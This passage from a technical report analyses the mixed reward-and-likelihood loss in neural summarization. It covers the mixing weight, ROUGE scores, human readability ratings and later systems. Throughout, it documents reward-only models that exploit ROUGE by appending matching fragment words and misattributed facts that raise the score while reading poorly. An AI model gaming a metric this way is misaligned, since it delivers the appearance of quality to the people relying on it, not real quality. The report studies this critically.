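For a word that people never write at this point, such as a period after "Lewis Hamilton has", $q_a$ is zero and the expression is negative only if $A_a$ is below 0.0016. The likelihood term can therefore suppress a misplaced period that barely affects ROUGE, but not one that raises ROUGE by 0.01 on average. Errors that barely affect ROUGE could well be common. Every word in a sample receives the same credit, so a stray period in an otherwise good summary becomes more probable by accident, and the likelihood term can gradually undo this.

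The formula also shows what happens to good words that lower the reward. Suppose people use a word half the time in some context, and it has an average disadvantage of 0.05. Training on the reward alone would drive its probability towards zero. With the likelihood term, the two pressures balance at a probability of about 1.6 percent. The network will seldom write the word, but it will still sample it occasionally and can learn from the result if the word turns out to be useful.

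These figures assume that training runs until the two loss terms balance and that each context has its own parameters. In a real network, all contexts share parameters, and training may stop much earlier. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that the likelihood term at this weight could prevent behavior that consistently raises ROUGE by a large amount.

### Why the weight means different things in different papers

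Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984 and report no other value. They call it a scaling factor for the difference in magnitude between the two losses, so the value does not mean that the objective is 99.84 percent ROUGE and 0.16 percent readability. Li, Lei and colleagues also say $\gamma$ is close to one because the losses have different scales. They tuned it to 0.998 on a headline dataset and copied 0.9984 for CNN/Daily Mail. By contrast, *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (2018) presents $\gamma$ as a tunable setting that balances the two objectives. In practice, $\gamma$ both corrects for the difference in scale and sets the priority of each loss.

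In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) connect the "very high optimal $\gamma$" of the 2017 paper with the shortcomings of ROUGE, and report that a better reward leads to a lower $\gamma$. But Paulus and colleagues did not show that 0.9984 was optimal. A high $\gamma$ also gives ROUGE more weight, so distrust of ROUGE would be a reason to lower $\gamma$.

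The scale of the reward could also explain a lower $\gamma$. One of Scialom and colleagues' rewards adds ROUGE-L to two scores from a question-answering system, with coefficients of 0.86, 2.27 and 0.64. If each score lies between zero and one, the total can reach 3.77. If reward differences were also 3.77 times as large, $\gamma$ would have to fall to 0.994 to keep the ratio at 31 to 1.

Other details of the loss also change the ratio. *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) uses the same weighted sum, but multiplies the log-probability by the ROUGE-L score without subtracting a baseline. A score of 0.40 then gives a reward coefficient eight times as large as a difference of 0.05 from a baseline would. The coefficient is also never negative, so training makes even poor samples more probable, though less strongly than good ones.

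Paulus and colleagues sum both losses over the tokens of a summary. Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, divide both by the number of tokens, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged if the sampled summary and the reference are equally long. Averaging one loss and summing the other changes the ratio by a factor of about 50. The symbols also vary between papers. Jiang and Bansal use $\lambda$ for the weight on the reward and $\gamma$ for something else, while *RewardsOfSum* (2021) uses $\gamma$ for the weight on the likelihood loss.

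The table shows how the ratio of the coefficients changes if someone reuses 0.9984 in a different setup. It assumes a ROUGE-L difference of 0.05 and 53-token summaries.

| Setup | Reward to likelihood |
|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 31 to 1 |
| ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100 | 3,120 to 1 |
| Full score of 0.40 as reward, no baseline | 250 to 1 |
| Likelihood averaged over tokens, reward summed | 1,650 to 1 |
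| Reward averaged over tokens, likelihood summed | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.9984 placed on the likelihood loss | 1 to 12,480 |

The reimplementation by pltrdy copied 0.9984 from the paper, after trying few other values, but used the product of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as the reward. The F1 scores in the post are about 0.37, 0.15 and 0.34, so their product is about 0.019. If a sample beats the greedy summary by 0.05 in ROUGE-L and by the same proportion in the other two scores, the product rises by about 0.01, and the ratio of the coefficients is 6 to 1 instead of 31 to 1.

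The post also reports trouble reproducing the published results. The weight may have contributed, but so may other differences. For example, the commands in the post start training with the mixed loss at a learning rate of 0.001, without a separate stage of likelihood training.

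## What readers found in 2017, and what the likelihood term cost

Paulus and colleagues scored the likelihood-trained, reward-only and mixed versions of their network with ROUGE and asked people to rate the summaries. The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but human raters found its summaries by far the hardest to read. The mixed model scored lower than the reward-only model on both measures, but its summaries received the best ratings of the three.

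### The price in ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues also trained and tested the three versions on a second dataset, articles and abstracts from the *New York Times*. The scores are F1 values multiplied by 100.

| Dataset and model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |
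| New York Times, likelihood | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| New York Times, reward only | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |
| New York Times, mixed | 47.03 | 30.72 | 43.10 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points over likelihood training, while training on the mixed loss raised it by 1.57. Adding the likelihood term therefore reduced the gain by 1.29 points, or 45 percent. The reduction was larger on ROUGE-L, the score used as the reward, where the gain fell 61 percent, from 3.59 points to 1.41. On ROUGE-2, the mixed model scored 0.07 points higher than the reward-only model, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance, since the table has only one score per model.

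Fragments could explain why ROUGE-2 did not fall with the other scores. A stray "In" or "And" can match a word in the reference, but it seldom forms a matching pair with the word next to it. If part of the reward-only model's score came from such words, a likelihood term that removed them would lower ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and leave ROUGE-2 about the same.

On the *New York Times* data, adding the likelihood term lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.19 points and ROUGE-L by 0.17, about 6 percent of each gain from reward-only training. Nobody rated the readability of these summaries, so the small loss has two possible explanations. The reward-only model may have written mostly normal sentences, which left the likelihood term little to correct, or it may have written fragments that the likelihood term failed to prevent. The ROUGE-2 scores favor the first explanation. Reward-only training raised ROUGE-2 by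 3.08 points on this dataset, slightly more than it raised ROUGE-1, but by less than a point on CNN/Daily Mail. A model that mainly added isolated words would not have gained so many matching word pairs. The *New York Times* abstracts are also shorter, averaging 40 tokens instead of 53, so the model had fewer chances to make errors.

ROUGE-2 is not a safe reward, even though the mixed model scored well on it. Training on it led to overlong summaries, probably in part because padding raises a low score more easily than a high one. With a ROUGE-2 F1 of about 0.15, the score rises if at least one in 13 added word pairs matches the reference. ROUGE-2 also counts a matching pair wherever it occurs, while ROUGE-L only counts words that continue the common order, so under ROUGE-L a summary gains less from continuing once it has reached the end of the reference.

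### The ratings

Paulus and colleagues randomly selected 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set and showed raters the competing summaries side by side, without telling them which model wrote which. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 10. The first version of the paper, from 2017, reports only readability scores, including one for the human-written summaries. For the ICLR 2018 version, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave every summary separate scores for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

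| Summaries | Readability, first version | Readability, ICLR version | Relevance, ICLR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 7.88 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 5.43 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 8.15 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Human-written | 9.85 | not reported | not reported |

In the ICLR version, training on the reward alone lowered readability by 2.58 points, and the mixed model scored 2.86 points above the reward-only model. The differences in the first version were almost the same (2.45 and 2.72), although all its scores were more than a point higher. The most common fault in the reward-only summaries was a series of short, truncated sentences towards the end.

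The reward-only model also had the lowest relevance, although ROUGE is supposed to measure content. The fragments may explain this too. Scialom and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings and found a correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. They point out that an unreadable summary conveys very little information. Raters who disliked the writing may also have marked a summary down for relevance without checking its content closely.

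Paulus and colleagues conclude that the mixed loss solved the readability problem of the reward-only model and still produced higher ROUGE scores than likelihood training. The ratings support this for their own network, but the experiment does not control for the amount of reward training. The mixed model gained less ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L than the reward-only model, and a reward-only model stopped when its ROUGE-1 reached the mixed model's 39.87 might have been just as readable. They do not report such a model, so some of the improvement in readability may be due to weaker optimization of ROUGE rather than to what the network learned from human-written text. Other researchers also cannot count on the same improvement, since a ROUGE-rewarded network that Scialom and colleagues trained with a mixed loss scored only 2.14 for readability.

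### How much better than likelihood training?

The mixed model's lead over the likelihood-trained model is much smaller, at 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance. Paulus and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for either difference.

The same three researchers, with a new first author, did publish margins a year later in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues, 2018). The average ratings for several summarizers were between 6.35 and 6.79, with margins of 0.16 to 0.19 on either side. If the 2017 averages had margins of 0.17 and independent errors, the difference between two of them would have a margin of about 0.24, which a lead of 0.28 would just exceed.

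Another set of ratings suggests more noise. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, obtained the summaries of the likelihood-trained and mixed models from Paulus and colleagues and had Mechanical Turk workers rate them, along with human-written summaries and those of two other systems. The workers rated fluency on a three-level scale. The variance was 0.26 between summaries and 0.32 between ratings of the same summary. For 100 summaries with five ratings each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average, is

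$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 + 0.32/5}{100}} \approx 0.057.$$

The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.08. Stretching a three-level scale to a 1-to-10 range multiplies this by 4.5, giving 0.36. That is probably too high, because Paulus and colleagues had raters compare summaries of the same articles, and an article that is hard to summarize lowers every model's score. If using the same articles canceled all the variation between summaries, leaving only disagreement between raters, the standard error would be 0.16.

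By this rough calculation, the mixed model's lead of 0.28 is between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Its lead of 2.86 over the reward-only model is at least eight standard errors. Converting between scales adds more uncertainty. Chaganty and colleagues found that ratings on a five-level scale were noisier than on a three-level one, so ratings on a ten-level scale may be noisier still.

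The first version of the paper reports a readability lead of 0.27, which is some support for a real difference. The strength of that support depends on whether both sets of raters judged the same 100 articles. If they did, the agreement shows that the ratings were stable, but any chance advantage a model had on those articles would affect both studies.

A sample of 100 was normal at the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed rating experiments from a 2019 language processing conference and found that 69 percent used 100 items or fewer. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that when two summarizers are 1 to 2 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall, a human evaluation on CNN/Daily Mail has about a 20 percent chance of detecting a real difference between them with 100 articles, and a 50 percent chance with 500. The likelihood-trained and mixed models are 1.57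 points apart in ROUGE-1 F1, which suggests that 100 articles were too few to compare them. The estimate is only a loose guide here because the raters in the 2022 study checked content and not readability.

The ratings that Chaganty and colleagues collected could help settle the matter. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ratings cover 500 articles, with five workers per summary, which would cut the standard error by more than half. The data are online, but Chaganty and colleagues' paper, which is about reducing the cost of human evaluation, does not give an average for each system. The data also do not include the reward-only model, so they cannot be used to retest the recovery from 4.18 to 7.04.

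Even if the lead is real, it is small compared with the gap between the models and human writers. In the first version of the paper, the likelihood-trained model scored 1.97 points below the human-written summaries, and the mixed loss closed 0.27 of that, or about 14 percent. Chaganty and colleagues print the mixed model's summary of an article about the television series *Mad Men*. It contains the words "is the end of a series of an era" and later turns into disconnected phrases about the Kent State shootings and Richard Nixon. They chose it as an example of a bad summary, so it is not typical, but it shows that the likelihood term did not always prevent incoherent text.

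### Three summaries of one race

On the article about Jenson Button, the mixed summary scores 44.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained summary and 50.00 for the broken reward-only summary.

The mixed summary has four complete sentences. The first two correctly report that Button missed his 100th race for McLaren because of a technical failure. The third is "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense. In the article, the 11 races are those since Lewis Hamilton and his teammate Nico Rosberg collided in Belgium. The fourth sentence starts with "He quizzed after Nico Rosberg accused Lewis Hamilton" and leaves out what Button asked.

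The likelihood-trained summary contains the same fourth sentence, one fragment ("The Briton.") and a false claim that Button has been in Azerbaijan. On this article, the mixed loss removed one fragment and replaced one false statement with another. The raters scored how well written the summaries were and how well they covered the article, neither of which directly measures whether the statements are true.

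We can see where the reward-only summary gets its score by counting words in the printed texts, treating hyphenated words as two and ignoring differences in word endings. The reference has 61 words. The reward-only summary has 53, and 30 of them match words in the reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.53. The published score is slightly lower, probably because the models worked on text with placeholders instead of names.

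The reward-only summary ends with 14 words of fragments, starting at "Lewis Hamilton has." Five of these words match ("Lewis", "Hamilton", "In", "races" and "And"). Without this ending, 25 of 39 words match and F1 is 0.50, so the fragments add almost three points. The mixed summary scores 0.47 by the same count, so the reward-only summary would still have scored higher without its worst part, but by about half the margin.

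Much of the rest comes from the words just before the fragments: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." All 11 of these words occur in the reference, so they get full credit, because ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of who did what. But in the reference, Hamilton out-qualified Rosberg and finished ahead of him, and Button did not start the race in Bahrain.

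How the fragments affect ROUGE-L, the reward, depends on how the program handles sentences. If it treats each text as a single string, the fragments lower ROUGE-L F1 from 0.38 to 0.37, because most of their matching words come too late to fit the order of the reference. Lin also defined a version for longer summaries, which compares each reference sentence with every generated sentence and combines the matches. In that version, "Lewis Hamilton has" counts even though it comes late, and the fragments raise the score slightly. Paulus and colleagues do not say which version they used in training.

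### The number in the abstract

The abstract of the first version says that "our model" reaches a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 on CNN/Daily Mail, 5.7 points above the previous best, and that human evaluation shows it "produces higher quality summaries". But the reward-only model scored 41.16 and received the worst ratings, while the claim of higher quality refers to the mixed model, which scored 39.87. The mixed model beat the previous best by 4.41 points, of which the new network had already gained 2.84 with likelihood training alone.

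Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, left the reward-only scores out of their comparison, citing the model's bad readability in a footnote. Scialom and colleagues list both the reward-only and mixed models. Comparing a new system with the reward-only score of 41.16 means comparing it with summaries that readers rated 4.18 out of 10 for readability.

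### Does a language model capture readability?

Paulus and colleagues had justified the likelihood term by arguing that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does. Scialom and colleagues tested a version of this claim on the 2017 ratings. They scored the summaries with several automatic metrics and compared the resulting rankings with those of the human raters using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

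They computed the language-model score with BERT, a network Google had trained to predict missing words in a large amount of text. The score is based on perplexity, which measures how well BERT predicts the words of a summary. They also tried a question-answering score that needs no reference summary. A program turns sentences from the article into questions by hiding names, and a question-answering system looks for the answers in the summary. The score is the average probability the system assigns to the right answer.

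| Automatic score | Correlation with readability | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| BERT language model | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Question answering, from the article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The language-model score correlated more strongly with readability than ROUGE did, and less strongly with relevance, as Paulus and colleagues would have expected. But its correlation with readability was only 0.21, so it accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the readability ranks, compared with 2 percent for ROUGE-L. The question-answering score correlated with readability more strongly than either, perhaps because the system has trouble finding answers in garbled text.

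The advantage over ROUGE-L is also uncertain. With 300 summaries, three for each of 100 articles, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06. If the errors in the two correlations are unrelated, their difference has a standard error of about 0.08, which is as large as the difference. Scialom and colleagues give the number of rated samples as 100 in one place and 50 in another, and with 50 the uncertainty would be greater.

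If the 0.13 for ROUGE-L was calculated from the pooled summaries of all three models, the reward-only model probably lowered it, since that model has the highest average ROUGE-L and the lowest readability. ROUGE-L may then be a better guide to readability among summaries from the same model than it is across the pooled summaries. The pooled figure is still relevant to using ROUGE as a reward, because training on ROUGE produced the unreadable summaries.

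The BERT test examines the argument's premise, not the training method itself. BERT scored the generated summaries without seeing the articles, while the likelihood loss measures how well the summarizer predicts human-written summaries of particular articles. A weak correlation for BERT is therefore compatible with a large benefit from the likelihood term. The term could prevent gross errors, such as sentences that end after "has", even if language-model scores are a poor way to rank summaries that are all more or less grammatical.

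## How summarizers of 2018 and 2019 used the mixed loss

Within a year, the mixed loss had become routine in abstractive summarization. Jiang and Bansal, for example, justify it in one sentence, citing Paulus and colleagues' finding that training on the reward alone produces high-scoring summaries that are not fluent. Researchers mostly experimented with new rewards, and few trained a model without the likelihood term to see whether it was still needed.

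### Rewards for important and supported content

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the mixed loss in all their reward experiments "to ensure good readability". They started from the pointer-generator network of See, Liu and Manning (2017). At each step, its decoder can write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. A mechanism called coverage makes the decoder less likely to return to parts of the article it has already used.

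Ordinary ROUGE gives every word the same weight. Pasunuru and Bansal trained a separate network to estimate how important each word is, using a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages in which people had marked the answers. They assumed that words in the answers were important. Their first new reward is a version of ROUGE-L that adds up these importance weights instead of counting words. If $\eta(w)$ is the weight of word $w$, recall becomes

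$$R = \frac{\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{common subsequence}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{reference}} \eta(w)},$$

and precision has the total weight of the generated summary in the denominator. The network that supplies the weights had an accuracy of only 17 percent at finding the marked answers in new sentences, although rough weights may still be useful.

This reward does not discourage fragments. In the snow example, suppose "snow", "airport" and "forty" have a weight of 0.5 and all other words 0.1. The candidate "The airport closed after heavy snow" then has a weighted F1 of 0.34, and adding "And. Forty." raises it to 0.59. The gain of 0.24 is larger than the 0.20 under ordinary ROUGE-L because "forty" has a high weight.

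The second new reward uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows logically from another. In the example, "Snow closed the airport" follows from the reference summary, but "Snow closed the airport for a week" does not. The program averages the probability that each generated sentence follows from the reference. A very short sentence can score well because it contains so little information, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiply the average by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. But this rewards repetition, since a summary that makes the same supported statement twice gets about twice the reward.

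They combined two rewards by alternating between them from one batch of articles to the next, so they did not have to choose a weight for each. The rewards may still have unequal influence, because the one that differs more between sampled and greedy summaries produces larger gradients. The table shows their results on CNN/Daily Mail, with the mixing weights they list in an appendix.

| Training | $\gamma$ | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
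|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | none | 39.41 | 17.33 | 36.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.9985 | 39.99 | 17.72 | 36.66 |
| Entailment | 0.9999 | 39.53 | 17.51 | 36.44 |
| Weighted ROUGE-L | 0.9995 | 40.36 | 17.97 | 37.00 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 0.9999 | 40.37 | 17.89 | 37.13 |
| Weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 0.9995 | 40.43 | 18.00 | 37.10 |

The plain ROUGE-L reward raised the ROUGE-L score by 0.59 points, and the two new rewards together raised it by 1.03. Most of that gain came from the weighted ROUGE-L reward, which raised the score by 0.93 points without the entailment reward.

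The weight on the likelihood loss, $1 - \gamma$, ranges from 0.0015 for the plain ROUGE-L reward to 0.0001 for the entailment reward. All six models have the same architecture, so if the likelihood term made the summaries readable, it did so at weights that differed by a factor of 15. Pasunuru and Bansal do not report how readability changed with the weight.

Their reward training was also very light. They used only 5,000 articles, less than 2 percent of the training data, and a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate Paulus and colleagues used in their second stage. With the Adam optimizer, each update is then roughly a hundredth as large. The summaries may have stayed readable because the network remained close to its likelihood-trained starting point, whether or not the loss included a likelihood term.

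For each of 100 articles, Mechanical Turk workers compared a summary from the model with both new rewards to one from the original pointer-generator. For readability, they preferred the new model's summary in 54 cases and the original's in 33, with 13 ties. If workers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. For relevance, the split was 55 to 34, with 11 ties. The original pointer-generator was trained on likelihood alone, so the readability result is fairly good evidence that reward training with a mixed loss need not make summaries less readable.

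### A reward for new phrases

Pointer-generators copy so much that about 90 percent of the four-word sequences in their summaries also occur in the article. In *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński and colleagues wanted a summarizer that used more phrases that weren't in the article. They started with the 2017 network and its mixed loss, kept $\gamma$ at 0.9984, and made two changes.

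First, they added a novelty score to the reward. The score is the share of distinct three-word sequences in the summary that do not occur in the article, multiplied by the length ratio that Pasunuru and Bansal used. The total reward is 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty.

Second, they built a separate language model into the decoder. At every step, a gate filters the language model's internal state, and the network combines the result with the decoder's state to compute the probability of each word in its vocabulary. The language model was meant to handle phrasing while the rest of the decoder found content. They trained it only on the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries, which the likelihood loss already uses, although such a model could bring in knowledge from a large collection of text.

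Rewarding novelty can make summaries less readable, because a garbled phrase is almost always new. A 53-token summary has 51 three-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle of a copied passage creates three new sequences, which raises novelty by 3/51 and the reward by about 0.006. If the original word matched the reference, the change also lowers the ROUGE part of the reward by about 0.017, so the total reward falls. If the word did not match, the reward rises by 0.006 whether or not the new phrase makes sense. By the earlier estimate for this mixing weight, the likelihood term can suppress a word that people never write only if the word's average advantage is below 0.0016.

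The table shows how each change affected the scores on the validation data.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 39.21 | 36.27 | 25.4% |
| Likelihood, with language model | 39.43 | 36.45 | 26.1% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE | 41.02 | 38.13 | 24.2% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE, with language model | 41.06 | 38.01 | 19.8% |
| Mixed loss, ROUGE and novelty | 40.61 | 38.06 | 39.9% |
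| Mixed loss, ROUGE and novelty, with language model | 40.72 | 38.14 | 37.3% |

The novelty reward accounts for nearly all of the increase in new phrases, and it lowered ROUGE-1 by about 0.4 points. The language model made little difference to ROUGE, and it reduced the share of new three-word sequences with either reward. That share is about 72 percent in human-written summaries, far higher than in any model's summaries.

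Five people rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10. The full system scored 6.35 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the pointer-generator and 6.79 for a system trained with an adversarial network, which learns to tell human-written summaries from generated ones. The 0.41 gap between the full system and the pointer-generator is larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.25 based on the published intervals. The relevance scores were close, at 6.63, 6.73 and 6.74 in the same order.

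Although this system used the 2017 mixing weight, the 2017 ban on repeated three-word sequences and a language model in its decoder, its summaries were harder to read than those of a network trained on likelihood alone. The novelty reward seems the most likely cause, but we cannot tell which part was responsible because the raters judged only the full system's summaries.

### Rewarding the choice of sentences

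In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal avoided the conflict between reward and fluency by using two networks and training only one of them, the extractor, with the reward. The extractor selects sentences from the article one at a time, and the abstractor rewrites each one in a shorter form.

Training has three parts:

1. For each sentence of a reference summary, the program finds the article sentence with the highest ROUGE-L recall. The abstractor learns to turn the article sentence into the summary sentence, using the likelihood loss.
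2. The extractor learns to select the same article sentences, also using a likelihood loss.
3. Chen and Bansal freeze the abstractor's parameters and train the extractor by reinforcement learning. After each selection, the abstractor rewrites the sentence, and the reward is the ROUGE-L F1 of the result against the corresponding reference sentence. The extractor can also choose to stop, and it receives no reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference.

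In the 2017 method, when a sampled summary ends in fragments but scores well, training makes those fragments more probable. In Chen and Bansal's method, the reward changes only the extractor's probability of selecting each sentence. If the abstractor turns a sentence into a high-scoring fragment, the extractor may learn to select similar sentences more often, but the abstractor will not become more likely to write fragments. Reward training can therefore make the abstractor's existing faults appear more often, but it does not add new ones, so the abstractor does not need a likelihood term to counteract the reward.

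This protection reduced the ROUGE gain only a little. On the version of CNN/Daily Mail with placeholders for names, which Paulus and colleagues also used, reward training raised ROUGE-1 by 1.22 points and ROUGE-L by 1.13. The 2017 mixed loss had raised them by 1.57 and 1.41. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a summarizer can achieve much of the gain by choosing better content. In preliminary experiments, Chen and Bansal also trained the abstractor on the reward and found no improvement in overall ROUGE.

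Three Mechanical Turk workers compared each of 100 summaries from Chen and Bansal's final system, which also reranks candidate sentences to reduce repetition, with the pointer-generator's. On readability, they preferred Chen and Bansal's system in 133 judgments and the pointer-generator in 128, with 39 ties. On relevance, the split was 137 to 120, with 43 ties. Chen and Bansal write that their system is better on both measures, but its five-vote lead in readability is well within chance. That result fits their more modest claim that the system is as fluent as a conventional one.

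### Experts, crowd workers and copying

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) later had three experts who had written about summarization rate 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 articles. The systems included the pointer-generator and the three systems described above. The experts scored fluency, which here means the quality of individual sentences, and three other qualities from 1 to 5. After the first round, they reviewed the scores on which they strongly disagreed.

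Five Mechanical Turk workers also rated every summary, and their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary, which contained the phrase "was caught on camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency from the experts and 2.8 from the workers. A well-written summary of the same article got 5.0 from the experts and only 3.4 from the workers. Crowd workers seem to notice badly broken text, but their ratings are a weak basis for ranking summarizers of nearly equal quality. Most human evaluations in this literature used crowd workers.

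The next table lists the expert fluency scores and the share of four-word sequences that do not occur in the article, as reported in the original papers.

| System | New four-word sequences | Expert fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ROUGE-L reward, mixed loss | 9.5% | 4.86 |
| Pointer-generator, likelihood only | 9.7% | 4.79 |
| Selected sentences, rewritten | 31.6% | 4.50 |
| ROUGE and novelty reward, mixed loss | 39.5% | 3.65 |

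The two systems with a mixed loss have the highest and the lowest score, so the loss alone does not explain the order. The amount of copying fits the order better. The systems that copied most had the best sentences, presumably because journalists had written most of the words. Across all the rated systems, Fabbri and colleagues also found that fluency tended to be higher when summaries copied longer passages and lower when they contained more new word pairs. The top-scoring system also had only light reward training, which is another reason not to attribute its score to the likelihood term.

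The experts were less impressed with Chen and Bansal's system than the crowd workers had been. It scored 2.38 for coherence, or how well the sentences fit together, while the pointer-generator scored 3.29. That is plausible for a system that rewrites every sentence separately. Freezing the abstractor keeps the reward from changing how single sentences are worded, but it doesn't improve the connections between them.

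### The missing reward-only models

We can't tell whether the likelihood term made a summarizer readable without comparing it with the same network trained on the same reward without that term. Neither Pasunuru and Bansal nor Kryściński and colleagues report such a model. They had a practical reason to skip it, since the 2017 experiment had already produced an unreadable reward-only model. But that experiment used one network, one reward and one training schedule. A pointer-generator that copies most of its text, or one that receives only a little reward training, might never have produced fragments.

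*Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* also lacks a test of training on the reward alone. In its system, several encoders each read a different part of the article and exchange information before a single decoder writes the summary. Celikyilmaz and colleagues chose a $\gamma$ of 0.97 from three candidates, which gives the likelihood loss about 19 times the weight it had in 2017. They compared the mixed loss with likelihood training in a single-encoder model, where the mixed loss raised ROUGE-L from 33.83 to 35.49.

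Their main model, with three encoders, scored 37.92 in ROUGE-L, below the 2017 reward-only model's 39.08. They discount the higher score because the 2017 model had poor human ratings. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show how their own network would have behaved without the likelihood term. Their human evaluation compared one encoder with several. The coherence scores were close, at 3.69 and 3.75 out of 5, and they report significant differences only for focus and overall quality.

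Li, Lei and colleagues trained models on a reward alone, using either ROUGE-L or BERTScore. BERTScore uses the BERT network to represent each word in its context as a vector. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so a good synonym gets most of the credit that an exact match would.

| Training | News: ROUGE-L | News: BERTScore | Headlines: ROUGE-L | Headlines: BERTScore |
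|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 29.46 | 62.77 | 40.77 | 65.78 |
| ROUGE-L only | 33.89 | 60.11 | 42.73 | 61.46 |
| ROUGE-L and likelihood | 33.07 | 61.38 | 42.72 | 66.50 |
| BERTScore only | 30.96 | 66.93 | 41.73 | 67.06 |
| BERTScore and likelihood | 31.28 | 66.64 | 42.29 | 67.02 |

On headlines, training on the ROUGE-L reward alone lowered BERTScore by more than four points. Adding the likelihood term recovered the whole drop and barely lowered ROUGE-L. On news, it recovered about half of the drop in BERTScore and lowered ROUGE-L by 0.82 points. This is consistent with the 2017 result, although BERTScore measures similarity to the reference, not readability. When BERTScore was the reward, adding the likelihood term changed each score by little more than half a point at most.

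Li and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries of 500 articles from each dataset. The workers compared a model trained in its second stage on BERTScore alone with one trained on the standard mixed loss of ROUGE-L and likelihood. On news, they found the BERTScore model's summaries more fluent in 54.0 percent of cases and less fluent in 31.7 percent. On headlines, the figures were 45.4 and 28.8 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that their reward does not need a likelihood term.

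The model trained on BERTScore and likelihood also beat the standard mixed loss on fluency, by 55.8 to 28.5 percent on news and 40.2 to 19.6 percent on headlines. Its lead over the standard model was four to five percentage points larger than the BERTScore-only model's on both datasets, a difference within the sampling error. The workers did not compare the two BERTScore models directly, so the likelihood term could still have helped slightly. But the term increased repetition, for example from 7 to 20 percent of words on headlines.

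The standard mixed model was also a weak baseline, because its news summaries were very repetitive without the 2017 ban on repeated sequences. The ban might have narrowed the gap in fluency. Li and colleagues did not collect ratings for the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so their ratings cannot confirm that the likelihood term makes ROUGE-trained summaries easier to read.

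## How the mixing weight was chosen and what it changed

Summarization researchers usually copied the 2017 value of $\gamma$ or tuned their own on validation data, as Jiang and Bansal did. Tuning for ROUGE does not ensure readable summaries. On the 2017 results, it would have selected $\gamma = 1$, the reward-only model, which had the highest ROUGE-L but the least readable summaries. A few researchers published scores for several weights or several ways of mixing the losses, mostly for machine translation.

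### Varying the weight in translation

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Lijun Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained Transformer translation networks by likelihood first, then continued with a weighted sum of the likelihood and reward losses. They tried six values for the likelihood weight $\alpha$: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In this report's notation, $\gamma = 1 - \alpha$. The best value was $\alpha = 0.3$, or $\gamma = 0.7$. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over at least five runs.

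| Training | English-German | English-Chinese | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward only ($\gamma = 1$) | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Mixed ($\gamma = 0.7$) | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Adding the likelihood term raised scores by 0.25, 0.16 and 0.32 points over the reward alone, between a third and a half of the total gain. But in the 2017 summarization experiment, the term lowered the score used as the reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that it makes training more stable. They did not ask anyone to rate the translations, so their sweep did not measure fluency.

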